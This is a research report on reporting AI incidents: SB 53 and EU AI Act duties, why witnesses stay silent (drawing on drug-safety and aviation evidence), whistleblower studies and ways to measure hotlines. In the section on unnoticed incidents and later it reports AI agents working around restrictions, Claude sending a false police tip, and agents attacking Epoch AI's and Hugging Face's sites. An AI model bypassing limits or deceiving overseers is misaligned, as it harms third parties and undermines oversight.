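| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start date August 2026, but tied to high-risk rules that the EU has moved to delay |

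SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. Hardly any of the incidents from X would qualify, since their victims were mostly users who had lost files or time.

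Article 73 has a lower threshold of severity. It covers deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. However, it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain tools for hiring or medical diagnosis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems, in some cases until 2028. Article 73 has little to apply to without those rules, so it may not be producing reports yet.

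Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This is the part of the Act most relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

These reports may not fill the gaps in the public databases, because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined data, which should provide the first official count. A low count could mean that few serious incidents happened, that companies missed them, or that companies decided they fell below the threshold.

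SB 53 also requires the office to give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A survey could measure how many Californians know about it. Few of them are likely to witness a qualifying incident, but a contractor or an outside researcher might.

All these duties fall on identifiable companies. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a scammer clones a voice, the victim and the police may never learn which tool produced it, and the tool's developer may never find out about the scam.

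### Incidents that nobody has noticed

A reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic's recent experience shows that discovery can come late. On 9 October 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

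In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing the false tip "unacceptable".

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have made Anthropic notice the tip sooner, because the 72 hours would have started only once it did. The tip also would not have met the threshold, because it injured nobody. Anthropic described the impact of the actions as minimal, and published them although none of these laws clearly required it to.

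The police had the tip from the start but could not have reported it as an AI incident, because to them it was spam and nothing connected it to an AI company's test. Anthropic had records of what its model had done but would have had to look through them to find it. In the reporting funnel, the police failed at attribution and Anthropic at detection.

Staff may not look for incidents if they believe a test is isolated from the outside world. Anthropic blamed the cases it had investigated earlier in the summer on an evaluation in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The test's invented target also had the same name as a real website. After the October disclosure, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That prevents this type of incident more reliably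 than a shorter reporting deadline would.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing report. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published its own account, and the case was in the AI Incident Database by mid-November. But Epoch had two advantages that the Philadelphia police lacked, since it studies AI for a living and Trajectory had confirmed that the agents were its own.

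## Why do people who notice a problem stay silent?

People who notice a problem may not realise that anyone wants to hear about it, may not know where to report it, or may fear the consequences. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from medicine and is self-reported. Medical trials have shown that training can increase reporting of drug side effects several times over, although the effect fades. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with AI problems, and there is little evidence on what would persuade people who are afraid to speak up.

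### What people say about their own silence

Doctors, pharmacists and, in many countries, patients can send reports of suspected drug side effects to a national authority, which looks for patterns in them. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that health professionals leave more than 94% of these reactions unreported.

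*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) reviews 65 studies of the reasons. "Ignorance", meaning the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies. "Lethargy", which covers procrastination, lack of interest and other excuses, came up in 85%, fear of appearing ridiculous in 45% and lack of feedback in 9%. These percentages don't measure how many respondents gave each reason. A reason could appear in every study even if only one respondent in ten gave it, and could look rare if few questionnaires listed it, so the 9% doesn't show that feedback is unimportant.

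Respondents may also prefer reasons that don't make them look bad. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* reports that 66% of 210 pharmacists surveyed in Ghana blamed underreporting on a lack of forms and 43% on workload and lack of time. Only 1% said that reporting was not part of their job. Forms may well have been scarce, but a lack of forms is also an excuse that puts no blame on the respondent. The researchers could have tested this explanation by checking how many pharmacies had forms.

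A bigger difficulty is that people who never recognised a problem cannot explain why they didn't report it. Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, surveyed 1,108 doctors and pharmacists in Switzerland, about 2% of the national total. About 53% had ever suspected or diagnosed a drug reaction, and 51% had reported at least one. An earlier Swiss study, which they cite, put the reporting rate for hospital admissions caused by drug reactions at 5%, although the survey figures alone would suggest that nearly everyone who suspects a reaction reports it.

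Part of the difference is that a doctor who has reported once in a career counts as a reporter, and people who answer such a survey probably care more than most. But in a group that had worked for a median of 20 years, 45% said they had never suspected a reaction. Some of them had probably treated patients whose reactions they didn't recognise. Likewise, a survey of people who use AI at work can't show why they didn't report errors they mistook for correct answers.

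### Seven possible causes

| Cause | Groups most exposed | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognising a failure as reportable | Ordinary users, workers who correct AI output | Stated reasons |
| Not knowing the channel | All four groups | Stated reasons, a correlation, and trials that taught it along with other things |
| Effort | Workers, outside researchers, ordinary users | Stated reasons |
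| Fear of retaliation | Employees of AI companies, other workers | Stated reasons and case studies |
| Expecting no action | All four groups | Stated reasons and case studies |
| Legal risk | Outside researchers, employees with confidentiality agreements | Stated reasons and intentions |
| Assuming someone else has reported | Any group in which many people see the same failure | Stated reasons |

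Someone can notice a bad answer without thinking of it as something to report. In 10 of the 13 patient studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed, some patients lacked knowledge, for example of how to recognise a side effect or that they could report one. The share of patients affected ranged from 11% to 73%. AI products can add to the confusion. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, examined 32 products and found unclear wording and feedback tools that were hard to discover. It included only products that asked for feedback, so the market as a whole is presumably worse.

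A well-designed form can help people explain what they noticed. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that lets ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in generative AI. Of 45 users, 31 said the structure of its report form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms, though dozens of the reports were still hard to interpret. These users had set out to find harm, and the form might help less when someone comes across a problem by chance.

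People who know about a reporting channel are more likely to have used it. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* covers 1,164 health workers in Uganda, 14% of whom had reported a drug reaction in the past year. Those who knew whom to report to had 1.7 times the odds of having reported one, after adjustment for other factors. But people also learn where reports go by reporting, so some of this knowledge may be a result of reporting rather than a cause.

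People also tend to report problems to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A customer who gets dangerous advice from a bank's chatbot will probably complain to the bank. The company that built the underlying model will learn of it only if the bank passes the complaint on.

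The Swiss survey by Strobel and colleagues gives some support to effort as a reason for staying silent, although it is an easy reason to admit to. In the survey, 43% of respondents considered reporting too slow. The median respondent would spend at most 10 minutes on a report, and a standard report takes roughly that long at minimum. Reporting an AI flaw can take far longer if it affects several developers, each with its own form.

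Fear of retaliation mainly affects employees, because an employer can punish them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on 25 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, describes the personal risks they took by speaking out about potential harms. Their companies prioritized product launches, so an objection that might delay one was especially unwelcome. General workplace surveys also find that this fear is common, and anonymity doesn't always remove it. Wei and Heim cite research in which people worried about being identified even when nobody else knew they had filed the report.

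Legal risk comes from contracts and courts as well as from employers. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) sought interviews with people who measure harms such as stereotyping in AI systems. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns, and some of the 12 who took part refused to answer certain questions for the same reason. The study observed these refusals directly, but the reasons are self-reported. People who refused to talk to academics might still have been willing to report a flaw to their employer. The private bounties for jailbreaks place similar restrictions on outside researchers.

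It is harder to assess whether people stay silent because they expect no action. More than 90% of the Swiss respondents rejected the idea that reporting is pointless. But a drug authority employs staff to read reports, and users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) may have less reason to believe that reporting will help. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes a few who tried to report harmful experiences. A Replika moderator sent one user a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably attempted a jailbreak. Another user left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised problems on the company's chat server. A handful of interviews can't show how common such responses are, but users who receive them have little reason to report again.

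People may also assume that the problem is already known. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, 76% of physicians in one study gave this as a reason for not reporting an adverse drug reaction. Some patients in Costa and colleagues' review thought reporting was their doctor's responsibility. Leaving reporting to others can cancel the advantage of many observers. If ten people see a flaw and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40%. If each has only a 1% chance because the other nine might report it, the chance of at least one report falls below 10%.

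### What training changed in medicine

Experiments can avoid the weakness of stated reasons, because researchers count reports instead of asking for explanations. In *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found 11 randomised trials of teaching health professionals about drug reactions, and combined the reporting results of five. Professionals who received the teaching had 4.7 times the odds of reporting (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). Workshops had the clearest effect, at 6.3 times the odds. The estimate for telephone calls was 2.6 times, but it was so uncertain that the calls may have had no effect.

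Most reactions can still go unreported after an increase of this size. If the same ratio applied to individual reactions, a reporting rate of 5% would rise to about 20%. The results also varied widely between trials, and all five took place in Portugal or Spain, so the effect might be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

The effect of workshops also faded. Participants had 17 times the odds of reporting four months afterwards, 4 times at eight months and 3.1 times at 16 months. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital where reports rose sharply during a campaign and returned to their old level within a year of follow-up. People don't usually forget a reporting address that quickly, so the campaign may have worked largely by reminding people to report.

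Very large effects need particular caution. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes an Israeli study in which one medical centre, chosen at random, received posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, while two others were controls. The odds of reporting were 74 times higher at the chosen centre during the campaign, then gradually declined. Because only one centre received the campaign, something else there, such as a keen new manager, could have produced part of the difference.

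These trials also rarely isolate a single cause. A workshop can teach people what to report and where, make the task seem easier and persuade them that someone cares. Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel (2026), in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, studied a Saudi hospital before and after it introduced staff training, publicity and a form that people open by scanning a code. Even a large rise in reports could not be credited to the form alone. Dai and colleagues consider it an open question how a form's design affects people's willingness to report AI problems, and think only a working system can answer it.

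The medical results are most relevant to workplaces where professionals use the same AI tool every day. A hospital could teach doctors to report whenever an AI scribe drops a negation, much as it teaches them to report a rash after a new antibiotic. The hospital can easily reach its doctors, who have professional duties and can name the product. A chatbot company can't send its users to a workshop, and many AI harms, such as the gradual dependence on chatbots that Jiao and colleagues describe, involve no event as easy to recognise as a rash.

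### How aviation protects people who report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System combines confidentiality with limited immunity, and the two protect against different risks. Suppose a pilot accidentally leaves an assigned altitude:

1. The pilot reports the mistake to NASA, which runs the system but has no power to regulate airlines.
2. NASA removes the details that identify the pilot before it shares the safety information.
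3. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate airlines, may not use the report to punish the pilot. There are exceptions, such as accidents and crimes.
4. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar. A pilot who reported promptly can then usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the breach was not deliberate.

Confidentiality removes a reason for pilots to stay silent. Immunity also encourages them to report, since a pilot who says nothing gets no protection if the FAA finds out. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, according to Wei and Heim, who also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But nobody randomly assigned pilots to different levels of protection, so it is unclear how much each feature contributes.

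A copy of the system, set up for American railways and also run by NASA, has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough if employers won't take part.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. AI failures also occur in many industries at once, whereas the FAA deals only with aviation.

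The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so its promise not to do so is valuable to pilots. An AI engineer has no such licence and is more likely to fear dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. A regulator can't remove those risks just by promising not to punish the engineer. Pilots also know what counts as a departure from an assigned altitude, while an AI tester may have no rule that clear.

### Thirty people who did report

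Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who had overcome these obstacles. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields.

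At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one. Only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence of what widely available rewards would achieve. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, partly because of economic research and the programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. A similar office for AI would need enough staff to find the few useful reports among thousands.

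Four of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. The number who sought it is probably low because the sample was chosen from famous cases, and a named person makes a better news story. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, a range that allows for missing information. Beri and Baker therefore recommend anonymous reporting, even though few people in their sample used it.

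They also suggest an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have good grounds to report. This could be especially useful in AI, where it may be unclear whether a model still in development breaks any rule. They base the recommendation on their impression that many whistleblowers were highly distressed, and on another study in which 13 of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers had stress-related health problems. They did not compare people who received advice with people who didn't.

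At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. These figures don't show whether the same concerns are the main reasons other people stay silent, because everyone in the sample reported. For example, 100 of 1,000 witnesses might report a problem, 43 of them despite being afraid. If 43% of the 900 silent witnesses were also afraid, frightened and unfrightened people would have reported at the same rate, 10%. If 90% of the silent witnesses were afraid, only 5% of frightened people would have reported, compared with 39% of the others. A study of only the 100 reporters would find that 43% were afraid in both cases.

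Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation. They looked for information about colleagues who had chosen not to report, but found too little to publish as separate data. A better study would start with a known failure, list everyone who saw it, and interview both those who reported it and those who didn't.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports

Governments can also require reports. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Compulsory systems generally cover severe harm and apply to organisations, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary.

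A legal duty to report can lead a company to disclose a problem it would rather keep quiet. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states, however, exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell 13%.

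A duty to report helps much less when people fail to recognise a problem or don't get round to reporting it. Swiss health professionals must by law report serious or previously unknown drug reactions, and about two-thirds of Strobel and colleagues' respondents had learned of this duty in their training, but only 5% of drug-related hospital admissions were reported.

Purely voluntary systems also leave gaps. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports on incidents that the law does not require anyone to report, and an easy way for the public to report incidents.

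Wei and Heim give another reason to keep some of these systems separate. A regulator that wants to hold companies responsible needs names and evidence, but people may hide their own mistakes from anyone who can punish them. Near misses are also too common to handle in the same way as deaths. By one healthcare estimate, they are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. For AI, this favours requiring developers to report only severe incidents, with a protected voluntary channel for everything else.

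### When the recipient would rather not know

When a company receives a report, it learns something that others may later use against it. Suppose the maker of an AI scribe logs a complaint in March that its software drops the word "null", and the same fault harms a patient in June. The patient's lawyer may be able to obtain the log and use it as evidence of negligence, because the company knew of the danger and failed to act. Without the log, the lawyer would need other evidence of what the company knew or should have known.

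This gives companies a reason to make reporting difficult, or to answer reports without admitting anything. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Manufacturers have also used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. In investigations by the US road safety regulator, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problems it had denied.

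But ignorance is not a reliable defence. A court can ask what a reasonable company would have discovered, and a company that ignored a warning may be in the worst position. If the scribe's maker had investigated the March complaint and corrected the software in April, the same log would help show that it had acted responsibly. The log creates the most legal risk for a company that doesn't intend to act on reports, or that receives far more than its staff can investigate.

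Lawmakers could change these incentives by limiting the use of reports in court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from disclosure in lawsuits. The physicians were describing their intentions, not their actual reporting. Such protection could also deprive an injured patient of important evidence. A narrower rule might protect the voluntary report but leave the company's test results and ordinary records available to the court.

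Public bodies can have mixed motives too. According to Wei and Heim, a regulator may avoid asking for reports if receiving many would make it look ineffective. This is another argument for an independent recipient such as NASA.

### Which remedy suits which cause

A better form and more publicity could help people who don't recognise a failure as reportable, don't know the channel or give up halfway. The form could describe common failures in plain words, such as "the notes left something out", and fill in the product's name and version automatically. It could also ask people to report problems that others may already have reported, and explain that repeat reports help show how common a failure is. The medical trials suggest the organiser would have to repeat any publicity at least once a year.

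None of this would help much if an employee knows where the hotline is but expects to lose her job for calling it. She needs someone to report to whom her managers don't control, and a realistic prospect of compensation if they punish her. An outside researcher needs written permission to test the system and a confidentiality agreement that allows warnings to other affected companies.

People who expect no action need to see evidence that reports lead to changes. Two-thirds of the Swiss respondents wanted confirmation that their report had arrived, and almost as many wanted to know how often others had reported the same reaction. An AI company could provide both automatically, then publish the changes it had made in response to reports. It should set this up before it advertises the channel. Otherwise, a campaign may bring in a burst of reports, but reporting may then fall below its earlier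 level once colleagues see that the first people to report got no answer or lost their jobs.

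## How can the effectiveness of a reporting channel be measured?

A company can measure how well a reporting channel works by surveying the people who could use it, following up with those who did, and sending it test reports. The number of reports is a poor measure by itself, because a company may receive few reports either when little goes wrong or when staff don't trust the channel. Studies of corporate hotlines provide some benchmarks, but most of the reports they count aren't about AI. No frontier AI company appears to publish figures on how well its channel works.

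### Why more reports can be a good sign

Suppose two firms each have 1,000 staff, and in one year Firm A receives 40 reports and Firm B receives five. An anonymous survey then finds that 100 people at each firm saw a problem. If each report came from a different one of those people, the reporting rate (here, the number of people who reported a problem divided by the number who noticed one) is 40% at Firm A and 5% at Firm B. Firm A received eight times as many reports, but the two firms may have much the same problems, with managers at Firm B hearing about very few of them.

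The survey could also have found that only five people at Firm B saw anything wrong and that all five reported it. Firm B would have five reports in either case, so it has to ask its staff how many of them saw a problem.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two American professors, tested whether companies with more internal reports get into more legal trouble. They summarise their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Their data covered the reporting systems of more than 900 public companies and came from NAVEX, a firm that runs such systems for over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. They took three measures of how actively staff used each system, including the number of reports, and compared them with later lawsuits.

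The table shows the differences associated with an increase of one standard deviation in use, which is roughly the step from an average company to one that is more active than five out of six others.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lawsuits | About 4% lower | About 7% lower |
| Total paid in settlements | About 9% lower | About 20% lower |

The 2020 version of Stubben and Welch's study used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 firms, according to AIWI. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that the study also linked more internal reporting to fewer and smaller government fines.

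These associations do not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Serious misconduct can't easily explain why companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits, since it should increase both. If anything, it would hide some of the benefit of reporting. Good management is a more plausible alternative explanation. Managers who encourage staff to speak up may also be more careful about obeying the law, and would then face fewer lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which also fits this explanation.

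A company with many offices could test whether more reports lead to fewer lawsuits by promoting its hotline at randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but it only weakly supports the idea that increasing the number would prevent lawsuits.

### Seven measures and how they mislead

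| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness rate | Ask a random sample of potential users where they would report a problem, and check their answers | More people will say they know a hotline if the question names it |
| Reporting rate | Divide the people who reported a problem by the people who noticed one | People who didn't recognise a problem are missing from the total |
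| Substantiation rate | Divide the reports that investigators found correct, in whole or in part, by the reports they investigated | It can fall when staff begin to report honest suspicions |
| Time to reply and to fix | Count the days until a person replies, and the days until the problem is gone | An automated reply can count as an answer, and a closed case as a fix |
| Repeat use | Ask past reporters who saw another problem whether they used the channel again | Those who had the worst experience may have left |
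| Retaliation found on follow-up | Compare reporters' careers with those of similar colleagues | Numbers are small, and anonymous reporters are hard to follow |
| Early arrival | Divide the known problems that reached the channel before the press or a regulator by all known problems | Problems that nobody has discovered don't count |

A reporting channel can uncover more problems even as its substantiation rate, the share of reports that prove correct, falls. Suppose a company receives 20 reports a year, of which 12 prove correct, a rate of 60%. After a campaign asking staff to report problems even when they aren't sure, it receives 60 reports, of which 24 prove correct. The rate has dropped to 40%, but the company learns of twice as many real problems, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are wasting investigators' time. This matters particularly for AI, where a tester may have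 only a feeling that a model is slightly off.

The substantiation rate also depends on how unresolved cases are counted. Suppose investigators confirm 33 of 100 reports, reject 42 and lack the information to decide on 25. The rate is 33% of all reports but 44% of the 75 they could decide. A company that publishes the rate should therefore also publish how many reports were confirmed, rejected and left undecided.

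Speed is easier to measure, but a company can close a case quickly by not investigating thoroughly. Australia's corporate regulator (ASIC, 2025) asked companies how long their investigations took and how many reports they substantiated. Companies that took less than three weeks on average substantiated 15% of reports, while the slower groups substantiated between 26% and 33%. Only four companies were in the fast group, and they may have received weaker reports, so this is a reason to check fast investigations but doesn't prove that they are careless.

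The date when an AI flaw is fixed may matter more than the date when the company closes the report. For example, a company might close a jailbreak report after three days because it has passed the matter to another team, which blocks the jailbreak two months later. The closing date would then make the response look much faster than it was. The company should record both dates, and test the fix before recording the fix date.

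Retaliation is hard to detect because it may be subtle. One insider told AIWI that they expected indirect consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channel. A company that counts only formal complaints will miss most retaliation of this kind. It could instead compare reporters' pay, promotions, project assignments and departures with those of similar colleagues after 6, 12 and 24 months. But if ten people report and 15% of staff leave in a normal year, one or two of the ten would probably leave anyway, so somebody independent would also have to interview the reporters.

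A reporting channel is meant to let a company learn of problems before outsiders raise them, so one measure is the share of serious problems first reported through the channel. A company could list every serious problem it learned of during the year, with the date and source of the first warning. If 12 of 20 problems were first reported through the channel, five by journalists and three by a regulator, the share would be 60%.

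No ready benchmark exists for this measure, but surveys of fraud give a rough idea. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites a finding that organisations detect nearly 40% of misconduct cases through tips. Frauds detected this way had typically lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 months for those found by law enforcement.

An early warning does not guarantee action, though. Soltes also cites the US financial regulator's figure that 83% of people who reported to its whistleblower programme had first raised the matter internally, so their companies presumably had a chance to act before the regulator heard. OpenAI's executives had likewise received a warning about monitoring months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company should therefore record both when each early warning arrived and what it did in response.

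### What corporate hotlines receive

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) has the largest set of benchmarks and covers reports its customers received in 2025. ASIC's questionnaire is far smaller but includes companies that don't use an outside provider.

| | NAVEX customers, 2025 | Australian companies, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | 134 |
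| Reports | 2.37 million | 8,095 |
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Organisations with no reports | Left out | 22% |
| Substantiation rate | 44% (median) | 24% (average) |
| Time to finish a case | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |

The median NAVEX customer receives more than seven times as many reports per employee as the median Australian company, but much of the gap may come from which organisations each dataset includes. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company with 500 employees is included only if it received at least two reports per 100 employees. ASIC's Australian data includes companies that received no reports.

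The two also count different things. Some NAVEX customers record only reports made through the hotline and the web form, and they have a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees. Others also record emails, letters and conversations with managers, and they have a median of 2.36. ASIC compared its own figure of 0.22 with NAVEX's 2024 median of 2.21 for customers that record every source. The median for hotline and web reports alone was 1.04 that year, which makes the Australian companies look less unusual. ASIC cautions that the figures are not directly comparable, and mentions another provider, Safecall, whose clients averaged 0.27.

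An AI company with 3,000 employees would have about 50 reports a year at NAVEX's median and about seven at ASIC's. The same number of reports could therefore look low by one standard and high by the other. The company's own figure from the previous year is probably a better comparison, provided it hasn't changed what it counts.

Neither benchmark is very informative about AI safety. Workplace conduct, which includes harassment, discrimination and pay, makes up 48% of the reports in NAVEX's data, and 68% of the Australian companies named workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances as their most common type of report. A developer could match the benchmark with workplace complaints and receive no reports about its models, so it should count reports of AI flaws separately. The closest category in NAVEX's data may be product quality and safety, where investigators substantiated 69% of reports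 in 2025, but this category covers every kind of product.

NAVEX found a median substantiation rate of 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. The gap may exist because investigators often can't ask anonymous reporters the questions they need to, rather than because those reporters are less truthful. At the median organisation, reporters returned to the system at least once after 31% of anonymous reports. A technical report that omits the model's version may be useless unless the reporter can be asked for it, so an AI company that wants to act on anonymous concerns should measure how many reporters come back to read its questions.

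Investigators substantiated 16% of retaliation claims in 2025, a lower rate than for almost any other type of claim. Retaliation is hard to prove, and the employer is usually investigating its own managers, so the low rate is not good evidence that retaliation is rare. In ECI's survey, nearly half of the people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation.

A company that receives no reports has the most reason to check whether its channel works. Thirty of the companies that answered ASIC had received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. At the median rate, a company with 2,500 employees would receive five or six reports a year on average, and would receive none by chance in only about one year in 250. Rates differ between industries, and staff may settle problems informally, but ASIC advises companies with no reports to ask whether staff know about the channel,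 trust it and find it easy to use, and whether the company is recording reports correctly.

Few companies collect the information they would need to judge whether their reporting channel is effective. In ASIC's survey, 61% of companies used the volume of reports as a performance measure and 34% used the substantiation rate. Only 42% had asked employees in the past year about the whistleblower programme or whether they felt able to speak up. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, those that asked had a median of 0.59 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.25 for those that didn't. Large companies that trained staff regularly had 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.19 at those that trained staff only on joining and 0.05 at those that provided no training.

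ASIC takes the training figures as evidence that well-informed staff are more likely to speak up. This is plausible, since teaching increased reporting in the medical trials, but companies that train their staff every year probably differ in many other ways from those that don't. The groups are also small, with 53 large companies in total.

NAVEX sells reporting systems and benefits if companies believe that more reports are better. Its data are still valuable because they come from case records rather than people's memories. But its customers have all bought a reporting system, and 82% of the reports come from North America.

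### Testing a channel by using it

The simplest way to find out whether a reporting channel works is to send a test report. Surveys and case records can't reveal a web form that loses every report, because the lost reports leave no record. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the channels of nearly 250 large American companies this way. In his published paper, he reports that a fifth of them had an obstacle that hindered reporting and about 10% did not respond in time.

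The earlier draft, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, describes the method in detail:

1. **Choosing companies.** Soltes drew 250 at random from 685 US companies in two stock market indices of large and medium-sized firms.
2. **Checking access.** He telephoned each hotline he could find, asked whether he could make an anonymous report, and said he would call back later. He also followed the links to the web forms.
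3. **Sending questions.** He wrote four enquiries, about possible bribery, accounting manipulation, harassment and discrimination. Compliance officers at other companies helped to make them realistic. He sent them by web form or email over two months, in random order.
4. **Recording replies.** He returned to each hotline after about two weeks and ignored automated acknowledgements. If nobody had replied by then, he treated the case as closed.

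Soltes found 12 kinds of obstacle, including disconnected telephone lines, emails that bounced and links to the wrong page. One company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the hotline told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and say the number was right.

The 20% includes companies with a broken web link that might still have had a working telephone, so the share that could not be reached at all may be lower. But Soltes could not test 19 companies, some of which kept their contact details on internal pages, and he considers 20% a conservative estimate. Smaller companies, which he left out, may well do worse.

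Prompt replies did not always contain good advice either. One question described a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and who might later vote on the company's planning applications. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information. About half said yes and half said no, and one that said no explained that its bribery policy specifically prohibited the arrangement.

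A polite reply to a test report also doesn't show that anyone investigates. Soltes quotes a fraud investigator at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that before 2014 nobody had properly followed up the hundred or more fraud allegations its hotline received each year. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. The investigator thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

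False reports also take up investigators' time and could lead to an inquiry into an innocent person. Harvard's lawyers were concerned that Soltes's study might amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. Soltes therefore asked about things that might happen, used words such as "suppose", sent no further information when companies asked for it, and agreed not to name the companies.

An AI company could let an independent tester go further, because it can consent in advance. A test might work like this:

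1. The board approves a small number of tests, for example 20 a year, without telling the staff who run the channel when they will arrive.
2. The tester first checks every telephone number, link and email address, including those on internal pages. This takes a few minutes per channel and starts no investigation.
3. The tester then asks a question to which the company's own policy gives the answer. For example: "Suppose my team wants to release a model before the last safety test is finished. Who has to approve that?"
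4. When a person replies or assigns the case to an investigator, the tester reveals that it was a test. Until then, staff must treat every report as real.
5. The tester records whether the question arrived, how long the reply took, whether it was right and whether the sender stayed anonymous.

If each test took half an hour of staff time, 20 tests a year would take ten hours. They would detect a badly broken channel but not a rare fault. Even if all 20 got a proper answer, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at that rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%).

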